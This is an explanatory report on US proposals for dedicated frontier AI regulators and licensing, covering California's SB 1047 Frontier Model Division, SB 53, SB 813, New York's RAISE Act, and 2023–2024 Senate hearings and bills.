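# Proposals for dedicated frontier AI regulators in the United States, and their removal from bills

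## What is a dedicated frontier AI regulator, and how does it differ from a disclosure law?

A dedicated frontier AI regulator is a public body whose main job is to oversee companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. It can be a separate agency or a new unit inside an older one. Since 2023, members of Congress and state legislators have proposed such bodies, but most of the proposals have failed. The states that have legislated have mostly passed disclosure laws. A disclosure law requires a developer to publish its safety plans or test results, or to report serious incidents to a public office, but the developer does not need approval to release a model.

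California's disclosure law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025, requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law gives duties to three state offices that already existed. According to Governor Gavin Newsom's office (2025), companies and members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a company that breaks the rules, and the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year.

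A disclosure law imposes duties on companies, while a dedicated regulator is a government body that oversees them. A state can have either or both. New York has both. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) imposes disclosure duties close to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the act also gives rulemaking power to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services.

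### Which models count

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models. That definition is too vague for a statute, so legislators have instead relied on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a law covers a model.

The best-known example comes from SB 1047, the California bill by Senator Scott Wiener that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing in June of that year, describes which models the bill covered. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional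 data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model.

The law firm Foley & Lardner noted that President Biden's executive order on AI also used the 10^26 figure. The European Union's AI Act uses one-tenth of that. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 were trained with about a tenth of the computation in SB 1047's threshold, so the bill was aimed at models that, as far as anyone knew, did not yet exist.

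The committee explained why compute is an imperfect measure of danger. With better data and designs, a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause the harms the bill was about. Or models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and five years later nobody would want to test them rigorously when models a hundred or a thousand times larger were in use. The bill's fine-tuning threshold looked worse, at nearly a third of the computation needed for a model to be covered. OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Leaked and possibly unreliable specifications suggested that GPT-4's original training used about 13 trillion tokens, so those examples would be about one part in 65 million of its training text.

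A number written into a statute therefore goes out of date, and somebody has to be able to change it. The committee chose to let a new state unit, the Frontier Model Division, reset the operation counts by regulation from 2027, while only the legislature could change the $100 million figure. The authority to issue binding regulations that fill in or update a law is called rulemaking power. New York's bill started with the same two numbers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version follows SB 53's definition of covered models.

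### Who does the work, and what it may do

A bill's drafters decide separately what type of body to use and what type of power to give it. People who argue about "an AI agency" often treat these as one choice.

The body can be a separate agency outside any existing department. It can also be a division of a department, as the Frontier Model Division was in early versions of SB 1047. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes the Division as part of the California Department of Technology. The body can be an appointed board, like the five-member Board of Frontier Models that the Assembly committee added above the Division in June 2024. Or the drafters can give new duties to an existing office, such as an attorney general or an emergency services office.

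The powers range from light to heavy. The lightest is receiving reports, as California's Office of Emergency Services does under SB 53. A body may also issue guidance, which developers can ignore at their own risk, or make binding rules. It may accredit auditors, deciding which outside firms are fit to check a developer's work. It may be able to sue, or to refer cases to an attorney general who can. The power to sue may include pre-harm enforcement, which is legal action before any damage has occurred, for instance over a safety plan that a company never published. Under the June 2024 text of SB 1047, however, California's Attorney General could seek damages or a shutdown order only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat to public safety.

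The strongest power is licensing, which requires a developer to get permission from a public body before it trains or releases a model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for something close to this in June 2026. He wanted the government to follow the example of the Federal Aviation Administration and block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail safety tests. His request appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

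People can disagree about whether a bill amounts to licensing. The Assembly committee said in 2024 that SB 1047 did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime", and by the definition above that is correct, because no official had to approve a release. The developer judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and it could file its first certification with the state up to 30 days after the model came out. But from 2028 it would also have needed a certificate from an accredited private auditor before release, which is close to licensing by a private firm instead of the state.

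The history of SB 813, a California bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, shows that the body a bill proposes and the powers it grants can change separately. The bill concerned private organizations that assess AI systems for safety. It covered AI in general, so its proposed commission would have had a broader scope than a strictly frontier regulator. The table combines the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) with the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

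| Version | Who would act | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Attorney General (existing office) | Designate private certifiers for three-year terms, make rules for them, charge fees |
| January 2026 | California AI Standards and Safety Commission (new) | Designate private verifiers, make rules, charge fees |
| June 2026 | The same commission, now with seven members | Publish standards, procedures and criteria |
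| From August 24, 2026; signed September 9 | Government Operations Agency (existing) | Set criteria for private verifiers, designate them, set procedures for suspending them |

Between spring 2025 and January 2026, the job moved from an existing office to a new body with much the same powers. Between January and June, the new body lost its powers to make rules and charge fees. The June commission was very weak, because nobody would have faced liability merely for ignoring its standards. A legislature could create an even weaker office that only collects reports.

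An existing agency can also hold quite strong powers. The final SB 813 does not require any company to hire a verifier, but lawmakers paired it with AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, from January 1, 2029 nobody in California may sell or carry out an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Registration is less demanding than a full licence and applies only to auditors, not developers, but auditors still need an existing agency's permission to work. After the signing, on September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and to advise him by mid-November 2026 on placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies and on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

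### How a body drops out of a bill

A California bill goes first to policy committees, which consider its substance and can rewrite it heavily. They can expand or cut a proposed regulator. In June 2024, the Assembly privacy committee moved the Frontier Model Division to the Government Operations Agency, gave it new duties and placed it under the Board.

Bills that cost the state money then go to the appropriations committee of each house. RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (2026), a notice from an association of rural counties, explains the procedure. If a bill's cost is above a set threshold, the committee places it on a "suspense file" and decides on the whole file at one hearing. Some bills pass, often with amendments that make them cheaper, and the committee holds the rest, which normally ends their chances for the year. Because new staff and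 new offices cost money, this procedure gives a committee meant to review costs considerable influence over who will enforce a law.

The committees give very little explanation, so readers usually have to infer why a proposed body was dropped at this stage. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026), which lists the results for August 13, has about a line for most bills. In one entry, the committee explains that it struck a section of an electricity bill to reduce the workload of the Public Utilities Commission. The entry for a bill on an Office of Food Security and Affordability is just "Hold in committee."

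The timing of a cut can also mislead. SB 813's commission was still in the bill after the August 13 hearing, where the only change was to remove language that made the bill depend on another one. The bill's author removed the commission by amendment eleven days later. A held bill can also come back. The Senate's appropriations committee held SB 813 in May 2025, and McNerney revived it in rewritten form the following January.

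The governor acts last. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, California's governor has 30 days after the session ends to sign or veto a bill, which becomes law if he does neither. He cannot send back a corrected text for signature, so a legislator who fears a veto of their bill has to make concessions before the final vote.

New York's governor has more leeway because she can sign a bill on condition that the legislature soon passes an agreed rewrite, known in New York as a chapter amendment. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The law firm Davis Polk reports that her approval depended on the legislature passing the agreed changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the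 bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Lawmakers introduced the rewrite in early January 2026, and she signed it on March 27. The rewritten law, which includes the new office, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Federal law can also override state law (preemption), so Congress could pass a statute that cancels a state's AI duties and any office that enforces them. Preemption was already a threat when Hochul signed, because President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI regulation only days before, as the National Law Review noted.

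### The puzzle

California legislators removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047 in August 2024 and the commission from SB 813 two years later. In between, SB 53's disclosure duties became law, with three existing offices to oversee them. Legislators and companies may accept duties more readily than a new body, but the evidence is mixed. The California Senate passed SB 813 by 31 to 7 in January 2026, when it contained the commission, and by 39 to 0 in August, when it did not. By then the bill had also lost the powers to make rules and charge fees, so it is unclear which change mattered. Tech trade associations also opposed the mild June version, either because they disliked the new body or because they disliked state standards for AI audits, whoever wrote them. In New York, the governor and the legislature agreed on a new office with the power to make rules.

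## Who proposed a federal licensing agency in 2023 and 2024, and what became of the idea?

The best-known proposal came on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license the most powerful AI models. The agency would have regulated his own company. Several senators from both parties liked the idea. Over the next nineteen months, senators published two frameworks that would have required licences and introduced three bills for new federal bodies with some authority over AI. Congress passed none of the bills.

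### The May 2023 hearing

According to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman first raised licensing cautiously, as one thing the government "might consider" alongside testing requirements. He was more definite when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would adopt if they were in charge. Altman said he would create an agency that licensed any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Auditors independent of both the company and the agency would check the results.

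Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power and wanted an agency that could license AI companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear plants. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed, as did Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI systems. Marcus wanted a cabinet-level organization that would review a product's safety before it reached roughly 100 million people, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs, and could recall it afterwards.

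Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed and argued for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI instead of rules for the technology itself. Congress would define the riskiest uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would assess the impact of those uses and tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. Existing regulators could enforce much of this in their own fields. When Graham asked whether the country should have an agency for the technology, she answered, "I don't think so."

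Her opposition softened during questioning. She told Graham that some tools might need a licence, agreed with Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency. By the end of the morning, no witness had ruled out a new agency.

The law firm Pillsbury counted four senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing: Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Booker. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, doubted that an agency would work and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more.

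When Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not picture a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI, Altman answered that he did not want one for what models could do at the time. He wanted it for later systems, as companies approached artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). GPT-4, his company's best model then, would presumably not have needed a licence.

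### What a licensing regime would contain

The witnesses gave only outlines. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out a fuller design. Its 24 listed authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers, though they did not necessarily all agree with every claim.

They gave three reasons why frontier models need specific rules. A model can develop dangerous capabilities that its developer did not expect. Once it is widely used, the developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it. And capabilities spread quickly because people copy, steal or leak models. Serious risks can therefore arise while a company is building a model, before anyone uses it in a hospital or a bank. This is their main disagreement with IBM, whose preferred rules would apply only to particular uses and so would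 come too late for a model stolen before release.

The proposal had three parts, beginning with safety standards written by developers, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives, which could later become legal requirements. At a minimum, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine them, decide how to release each model based on its assessed risk, and monitor it after release. The paper acknowledged that nobody yet had a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

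The government would also need to know what developers were doing. It could invite voluntary disclosure, require reports, audit companies or protect whistleblowers. The authors warned that whoever held this information would have to guard it well.

Finally, someone would have to make developers comply. The paper described voluntary certification as the mildest option and probably not enough. A supervisory authority could publicly name companies that broke the rules, fine them or, in extreme cases, shut them out of the market. A licence would let the government check compliance beforehand instead of acting only after a violation.

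A government could require a licence to deploy a model or a licence to develop one. A deployment licence would resemble drug approval, with the developer showing that it had met the standards before releasing the model widely. A development licence would apply before training, and the developer might have to show that it could protect the model from theft and had assessed the risks of the planned training run. Licences at this earlier stage are less common, but they have precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens in the United States must register and accept inspections.

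The paper was more cautious about licensing than Altman had been in his answer to Kennedy. It described licensing as justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and said it might be excessive for the models of 2023. The paper did not choose between a new agency and an existing one, though it called the choice "a very important question."

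### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On September 7, 2023, Hawley and the subcommittee's chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, announced their own plan, according to a 2023 post by the law firm Akin Gump on the senators' framework. Blumenthal's office published the one-page text, which first proposes "a licensing regime administered by an independent oversight body."

Companies would have to register with that body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The senators combined Altman's concern with powerful models and IBM's concern with risky uses in one rule. They also went further than Altman by giving GPT-4 as an example, since he had said that models of that generation did not need licences. Anderljung and colleagues had warned that licensing such models might be too heavy a burden.

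To get a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. Because these conditions mostly concern how a company is run, a developer could meet them without any official deciding that a particular model was safe, whereas Altman and Marcus had both wanted each powerful model to pass a test or review.

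The body could audit "companies seeking licenses," but the senators did not specify whether audits could continue once a company had its licence. They wanted the body to cooperate with other enforcers and suggested that Congress consider giving state attorneys general the same enforcement powers. The body would also run a public database of models and serious incidents, and report on AI's effects on the economy, including jobs.

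The senators addressed conflicts of interest in one sentence. Staff would be subject to "strong conflict of interest rules" to reduce the risk that the industry would capture its regulator or that officials would move back and forth between the two. The senators did not specify the rules. Anderljung and colleagues had listed some possible measures, such as a waiting period before former regulators may work for companies they regulated, and rotation of staff between roles.

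The other four clauses did not depend on a licence. The senators wanted both the oversight body and private citizens, through lawsuits, to be able to hold companies liable for harm. They also wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, which shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. They would have restricted exports of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries, required developers to disclose information about training data and safety, and given people a right to human review of important automated decisions. Hawley had asked for the right to sue in May, and the proposal combined it with an agency.

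The senators set no compute threshold or other test for a "sophisticated" model, and they did not list the high-risk uses. They also did not say whether a company needed a licence before training or only before release, when the body could revoke a licence, who would appoint the body's leaders, or who would fund it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Congress would have to define the key terms before anyone could license AI firms, and noted news reports that a bill would follow.

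A year later the plan was still a framework. AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, lists the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* as proposed, in an entry that uses a text collected in September 2024. In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill for federal oversight of the most advanced systems. The news site PYMNTS contrasted the bill with the White House's preference for minimal regulation.

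### Other federal bodies that senators proposed

Four other proposals from these two years would have given a federal body authority over AI, but only the Romney group's framework clearly called for a licence before release.

| Proposal | Date | Who would act | What it covered | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Platform Commission Act (Bennet, Welch) | May 18, 2023 | New five-member commission | Digital platforms, including AI products | Referred to the Commerce Committee |
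| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (Warren, Graham) | July 27, 2023 | New commission | Digital platforms | Referred to the Judiciary Committee |
| Framework on extreme risks (Romney, Reed, Moran, King) | April 2024 | Four options, new and existing | Future frontier models | Led to the bill below |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (the same four and Hassan) | December 19, 2024 | New office in the Commerce Department | Frontier models | Introduced |

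Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, had introduced his first Digital Platform Commission bill before the hearing, in May 2022, but it never got past the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the news site MeriTalk. He and Welch reintroduced it two days after Altman testified, with changes to cover AI. They expanded the definition of a digital platform to include online services whose content comes mainly from algorithms. Certain platforms would also have had to carry out audits and publish risk assessments, according to Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023).

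The commission could have made rules, investigated and fined companies, and put extra duties on platforms it judged "systemically important", according to Sen. Michael Bennet's office (2024). In a September 2023 letter to the Senate majority leader, Bennet (2023) argued that AI required a new federal agency and compared his commission to the Federal Communications Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. But the commission would mainly have regulated online services. Its authority probably would not have covered a model that a company had trained but not yet offered to anyone, although that stage was one of those that worried Anderljung and colleagues.

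Two months after Graham pressed Altman on licences, he joined the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren on a bill for a commission to regulate platforms, covering competition, privacy and national security. LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) shows the bill was still pending in the Judiciary Committee.

The group of four senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, took a much narrower approach. In a letter that Sen. Jack Reed's office (2024) published, they proposed that developers guard against four extreme risks: the development of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. According to Government Technology's *Congressional Framework Would Address Extreme AI Risks*, a frontier model had to exceed the computing threshold in President Biden's executive order and be either capable of tasks in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity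 or nuclear development, or meant for them. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) gave ChatGPT, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models, but the framework was about future models.

Under the licence described in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, an oversight body would evaluate each frontier model before release, considering only whether it had adequate safeguards against the four risks. The body would then decide how widely the developer could share the model. A low-risk model might get a licence for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

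The senators left open who would do this work. KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* lists the options:

- a new interagency body to coordinate existing agencies
- the Commerce Department, through its standards institute (NIST) and its export-control bureau
- the Energy Department, which has the national laboratories
- a new agency

Their bill, eight months later, combined two of these ideas. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Maggie Hassan's office, describes an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department. Of the three bills, only this one was devoted to frontier AI, and its sponsors wanted a new office in an existing department instead of a separate agency. They presented the bill as a national security measure under which the office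 would work with industry to protect frontier models from misuse.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for laws against catastrophic AI risks, welcomed the bill. The group's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) dates the bill's introduction to December 19. The 118th Congress ended about two weeks later, on January 3, 2025, and its unpassed bills expired. Romney, the bill's leading sponsor, left the Senate at the same time.

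Some supporters of federal oversight thought the Romney group's framework was too narrow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies dangers from advanced AI, praised the framework in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) but asked the senators to add loss of control to the risks it covered. A system that people cannot control could cause a catastrophe even if its users meant well, and a licensing test that covered only help with weapons could miss this risk.

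### The arguments over licensing

Supporters of licensing raised several of the main objections themselves. When Welch asked the witnesses about the dangers of an agency, Altman said that OpenAI could handle a regulatory burden that would crush a smaller company. Marcus added that the rules might do little except keep small competitors out. Hawley worried that agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they oversee.

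Altman responded that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, with lighter rules for startups and researchers. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller developers with the cost of compliance. A threshold protects startups that build modest models, but one that wants to compete with OpenAI would have to cross it and get a licence just as it becomes a serious rival. How much this matters depends on how many such rivals there would be without licensing. Altman expected very few companies to be able to afford frontier models, and thought one advantage was that the government would have fewer developers to watch. Booker was alarmed by the prospect of so few developers.

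Open models are harder to license. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy and modify it, and a regulator that later withdraws the licence cannot get the copies back. The regulator therefore has to make the right decision before release, and a cautious one may refuse releases that would have been harmless. Anderljung and colleagues called open release an important public good, partly because it lets academics study large models and hold developers to account. But they thought developers might have to hold back the most dangerous models until they could show that release was safe. They cited LLaMA, which Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, other people had posted its weights online. The Romney group's tiers were a compromise that still allowed open release of low-risk models.

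The supporters answered the objection about definitions least well. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman what a law should cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easy option, though the number would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of dangerous capabilities and, when Ossoff pressed him for examples, named helping to create new biological agents and persuading people or influencing their beliefs. Persuasion is a poor test if the aim is to exempt the models of 2023. Earlier in the hearing, Marcus had cited a study, not yet peer-reviewed, which found that opinionated language models were already changing users' views.

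Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation. IBM's alternative of regulating uses has a similar weakness, which Hirono noticed. The same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and its developer cannot know in advance which a user will want. The Romney group came closest to a workable definition by combining compute with a short list of dangerous fields, but this left out most of the harms senators had raised at the hearing, such as fake election information.

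Altman also warned that an agency might slow American companies and let China catch up. Marcus replied, when the senators were discussing a pause in AI development, by separating research from mass deployment. He argued that a country can keep developing better models and still check them before 100 million people use them. This is a good answer if a licence is required only for deployment, but not if one is required for development, since that could delay the research itself.

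Blumenthal, who later proposed an oversight body with Hawley, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them." Kennedy had asked Altman whether he would run such an agency himself. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send names of people who could.

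## What would California's Frontier Model Division have done?

The Frontier Model Division would have collected safety plans, yearly certifications and incident reports from the developers of the largest AI models. It would also have written guidance for them and, from 2027, reset the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law. It could not have approved or blocked a model, or sued anyone. Its powers changed considerably between February and July 2024, so an objection to one version of SB 1047 may not apply to another.

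### From the Department of Technology to a board

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), put the Division inside the Department of Technology, which mainly oversees the state government's own IT projects. The April 16 text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept it there, as did the version the Senate passed by 32 to 1.

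In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection moved the Division up one level, to the Government Operations Agency, which contains the Department of Technology. The same amendments gave the Division two new jobs, accrediting auditors and adjusting the compute thresholds, so it would help decide which companies the law covered and how strictly it applied to them. The committee added the Board of Frontier Models above the Division to make those decisions transparent and accountable.

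The Board would have had five members from January 2026. The governor would have appointed three, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed one each. The governor could also have appointed an executive officer to run the Board, again with Senate confirmation, and could have dismissed that officer at any time.

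The committee hoped that this mix of backgrounds would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias." But the section creating the Board set no terms of office and no conflict-of-interest rules of its own, although it reserved one seat for the industry that the Division would oversee. It also gave the Board few duties beyond "direct supervision" of the Division. Wiener agreed to keep working with the committee on the Board's structure and responsibilities.

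The bill changed again on July 3, after a hearing in the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The table compares the July text with the February text and the two June texts.

| Text | Location | Force of the Division's guidance | Auditors | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Department of Technology | Developers had to follow it, unless they had certified the model as safe | Division accredits them, but developers need not use them | Fixed in the bill |
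| June 5 | Department of Technology | The same, with a renamed exemption | The same | Fixed, with guidance from the Division on applying it |
| June 20 | Government Operations Agency, under the Board | Developers had to consider it | Division accredits them, and developers need a certificate before release from 2028 | Division resets it by regulation from 2027 |
| July 3 | The same | The same | No accreditation, but a yearly audit from 2028 | The same |

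### The Division's powers and their limits

The June amendments weakened the Division's guidance more than its other functions. Under the bill's February text, a developer that could not rule out dangerous capabilities would have had to "implement all covered guidance", including the Division's, before training. The developer's safety plan would also have had to meet any further criteria in the Division's guidance. The amendments deleted both requirements and only required developers to consider the Division's guidance, along with guidance from the federal standards institute NIST and other reputable standards bodies.

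Under early versions of the bill, the Division would also have convened confidential forums where developers could share ways of managing risk without breaking antitrust law, and it would have given the legislature technical advice. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed both among the Division's duties, but the bill no longer included them by early June.

The power to accredit auditors became important in June, when the privacy committee made audits compulsory from 2028. FastDemocracy (2024), a bill-tracking site, dates the amendments to June 20 and July 3, so the bill combined state accreditation with compulsory certificates for about two weeks. The July amendment left the Division only the task of issuing guidance on how to conduct an audit.

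The Division kept its power to make rules on the thresholds. The bill required it to issue its first regulation by January 1, 2027, and update it every year. It would have had to consider which models experts had identified as likely to cause severe harm, any similar federal thresholds, and comments from academics, industry, government and open-source developers. If it had missed the deadline, the thresholds in the bill would have stayed in force.

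The Division's power to change the computing threshold was limited because it could not change the $100 million cost floor. It would only have published the yearly inflation adjustment that the bill required. Suppose that training a model with 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million, so training with 10^25 costs $10 million. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, the European Union's figure, would have brought in no new models, since every training run between the two thresholds would cost less than the floor. If the price of computing then halved, a developer would need 2 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, and the law would not cover models trained with fewer, whatever the Division did. The privacy committee recognised that the legislature might then have to update the $100 million figure.

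For newly trained models, the Division's main option would therefore have been to reduce the law's coverage by raising the threshold. It could have expanded coverage of fine-tuned models, because in June and July the bill had no cost floor for someone who fine-tuned a covered model. At the price assumed above, the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations represents about $30 million of computing. If the Division had cut that threshold by a factor of ten, a company spending $3 million on fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that follow. The committee's assurance that the bill only affected models costing more than $100 million was therefore less reliable for companies that built on other people's models. The version the California Legislature passed in August closed this gap with a $10 million floor for fine-tuning.

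The Division could not sue over possible violations, only advise the Attorney General about them. Under the February version of the bill, that advice might have carried great weight, because the Attorney General had to sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law. By late June, the bill let the Attorney General decide whether to sue.

The Division would also have had some indirect influence in court by drafting model jury instructions for cases under the law. The Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, could have adopted or ignored them. The June text required the Division to consider, among other things, whether a developer's safety plan was better or worse than those of comparable developers. The Division would have been well placed to compare the plans because it would have received all of them.

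### One model under the June version

A hypothetical developer decides in 2027 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million, and to release it in spring 2028. This example assumes that the Division has left the threshold at 10^26 operations.

The developer uses its own reasonable estimate of the model's cost to determine that the law covers it. Before training starts, the developer must write a safety and security protocol that describes how it will test the model, which results would give reasonable assurance that the model is safe enough, and when it would shut the model down. It sends a copy to the Division.

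Division staff read the plan but do not approve it, and the bill gives them no power to send it back or delay training. If they think it does not comply with the law, they can advise the Attorney General. They can also ask for more in guidance, which this developer and its competitors would have to consider. If the developer changes the plan, it must send the Division the new version within ten business days.

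A developer might also file nothing. If it rented its computers, the company operating them would have to check who the customer was and whether it intended to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years, and give them to the Division or the Attorney General on request. The Division could discover an unreported training run from these records, but only if it knew which company to ask.

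Now suppose that someone steals the model's weights during training, and that the theft clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The developer has 72 hours after learning of it to report to the Division. Three things can follow:

- The Division publishes the report without the developer's name, though with so few companies training such models, outsiders might guess it.
- The Division advises the Attorney General, if the theft points to a violation such as weak security.
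- An advisory committee appointed by the Division advises the governor on whether to proclaim a state of emergency. The decision belongs to the governor.

Before release, the developer assesses whether the model could cause critical harm, which the bill defines as mass casualties from certain weapons, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks, or something comparable. The developer adds safeguards and, in 2028, must also obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor. If the auditor refuses, the developer cannot lawfully release the model. The Division accredits the auditors but takes no part in this decision. The developer also may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, but the developer makes that judgment itself.

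Within 30 days of release, the developer certifies to the Division, under penalty of perjury, that it has complied with the law. It certifies again every year for as long as the public or its customers can use the model. The chief technology officer or someone more senior signs the yearly certification, which sets out:

- the critical harms that the model might cause
- the risk that the safety plan will not prevent them
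- how the signing officer checked that the company had complied
- the auditor's certificate

The Division would have reviewed these certifications each year and published a summary of its findings. If it suspected a violation, it would again have advised the Attorney General, who could have sued the developer. The bill allowed shutdown orders only in cases of harm or an imminent threat, but it did not limit civil penalties in this way, so the Attorney General could have sought a penalty for a missing plan or a late report before any harm occurred. The Division would have supplied much of the evidence.

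### Was it a licensing regime in effect?

The path of this model mostly supports the privacy committee's denial that the bill created a licensing regime.

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, came close to claiming the opposite, though the passage that the committee quoted does not use the word "licence". It was objecting to the June 5 version of the bill, which let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying before training that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. The Chamber pointed out that a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. It concluded that developers were in a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent them from training frontier models at all.

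The Chamber was right about the testing, and the committee removed the exemption partly for that reason. But the Chamber's conclusion does not follow, because the exemption was optional. A developer without one could still train its model after writing a safety plan and putting protections in place. The real obstacle was a separate rule that barred a developer from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained, which is also hard to judge in advance. The committee deleted this rule too, but kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

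Two provisions gave better grounds for calling the Division a licensing body. Under the February text, the Division could have set conditions for training without approving individual applications, by issuing guidance that developers had to follow before they began. Under the audit rule of June 20, if the Division had accredited too few auditors, or none, developers could not have obtained their certificates and releases would have stalled in 2028.

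By July 3 neither argument worked, because developers would no longer have needed a certificate to release a model. An auditor would still have reported on each developer every year and listed any violations. The critics had a reasonable case against the February version and against the June version as it would have applied from 2028, but a weak one against the July version.

In passages quoted by the committee, the Chamber of Commerce complained about vague duties, heavy penalties and regulating the technology instead of its risky uses. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers. None of the passages quoted from opponents mentions the Division itself, and both groups' complaints would have applied equally if an existing office had received the filings.

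### What it would have cost

From February on, the bill required the Division to charge fees, including one for each certification, that would cover its reasonable costs and no more. The fees would have gone into a new Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, and the Division could have spent them only after the legislature appropriated the money.

At first, there might have been nobody to file a certification and pay the fee, because no known model was yet large enough for the law to cover. The Division would still have needed staff to write guidance and prepare the 2027 regulation. The July text appropriated no money for this, so the state would probably have had to pay for the first years from other funds.

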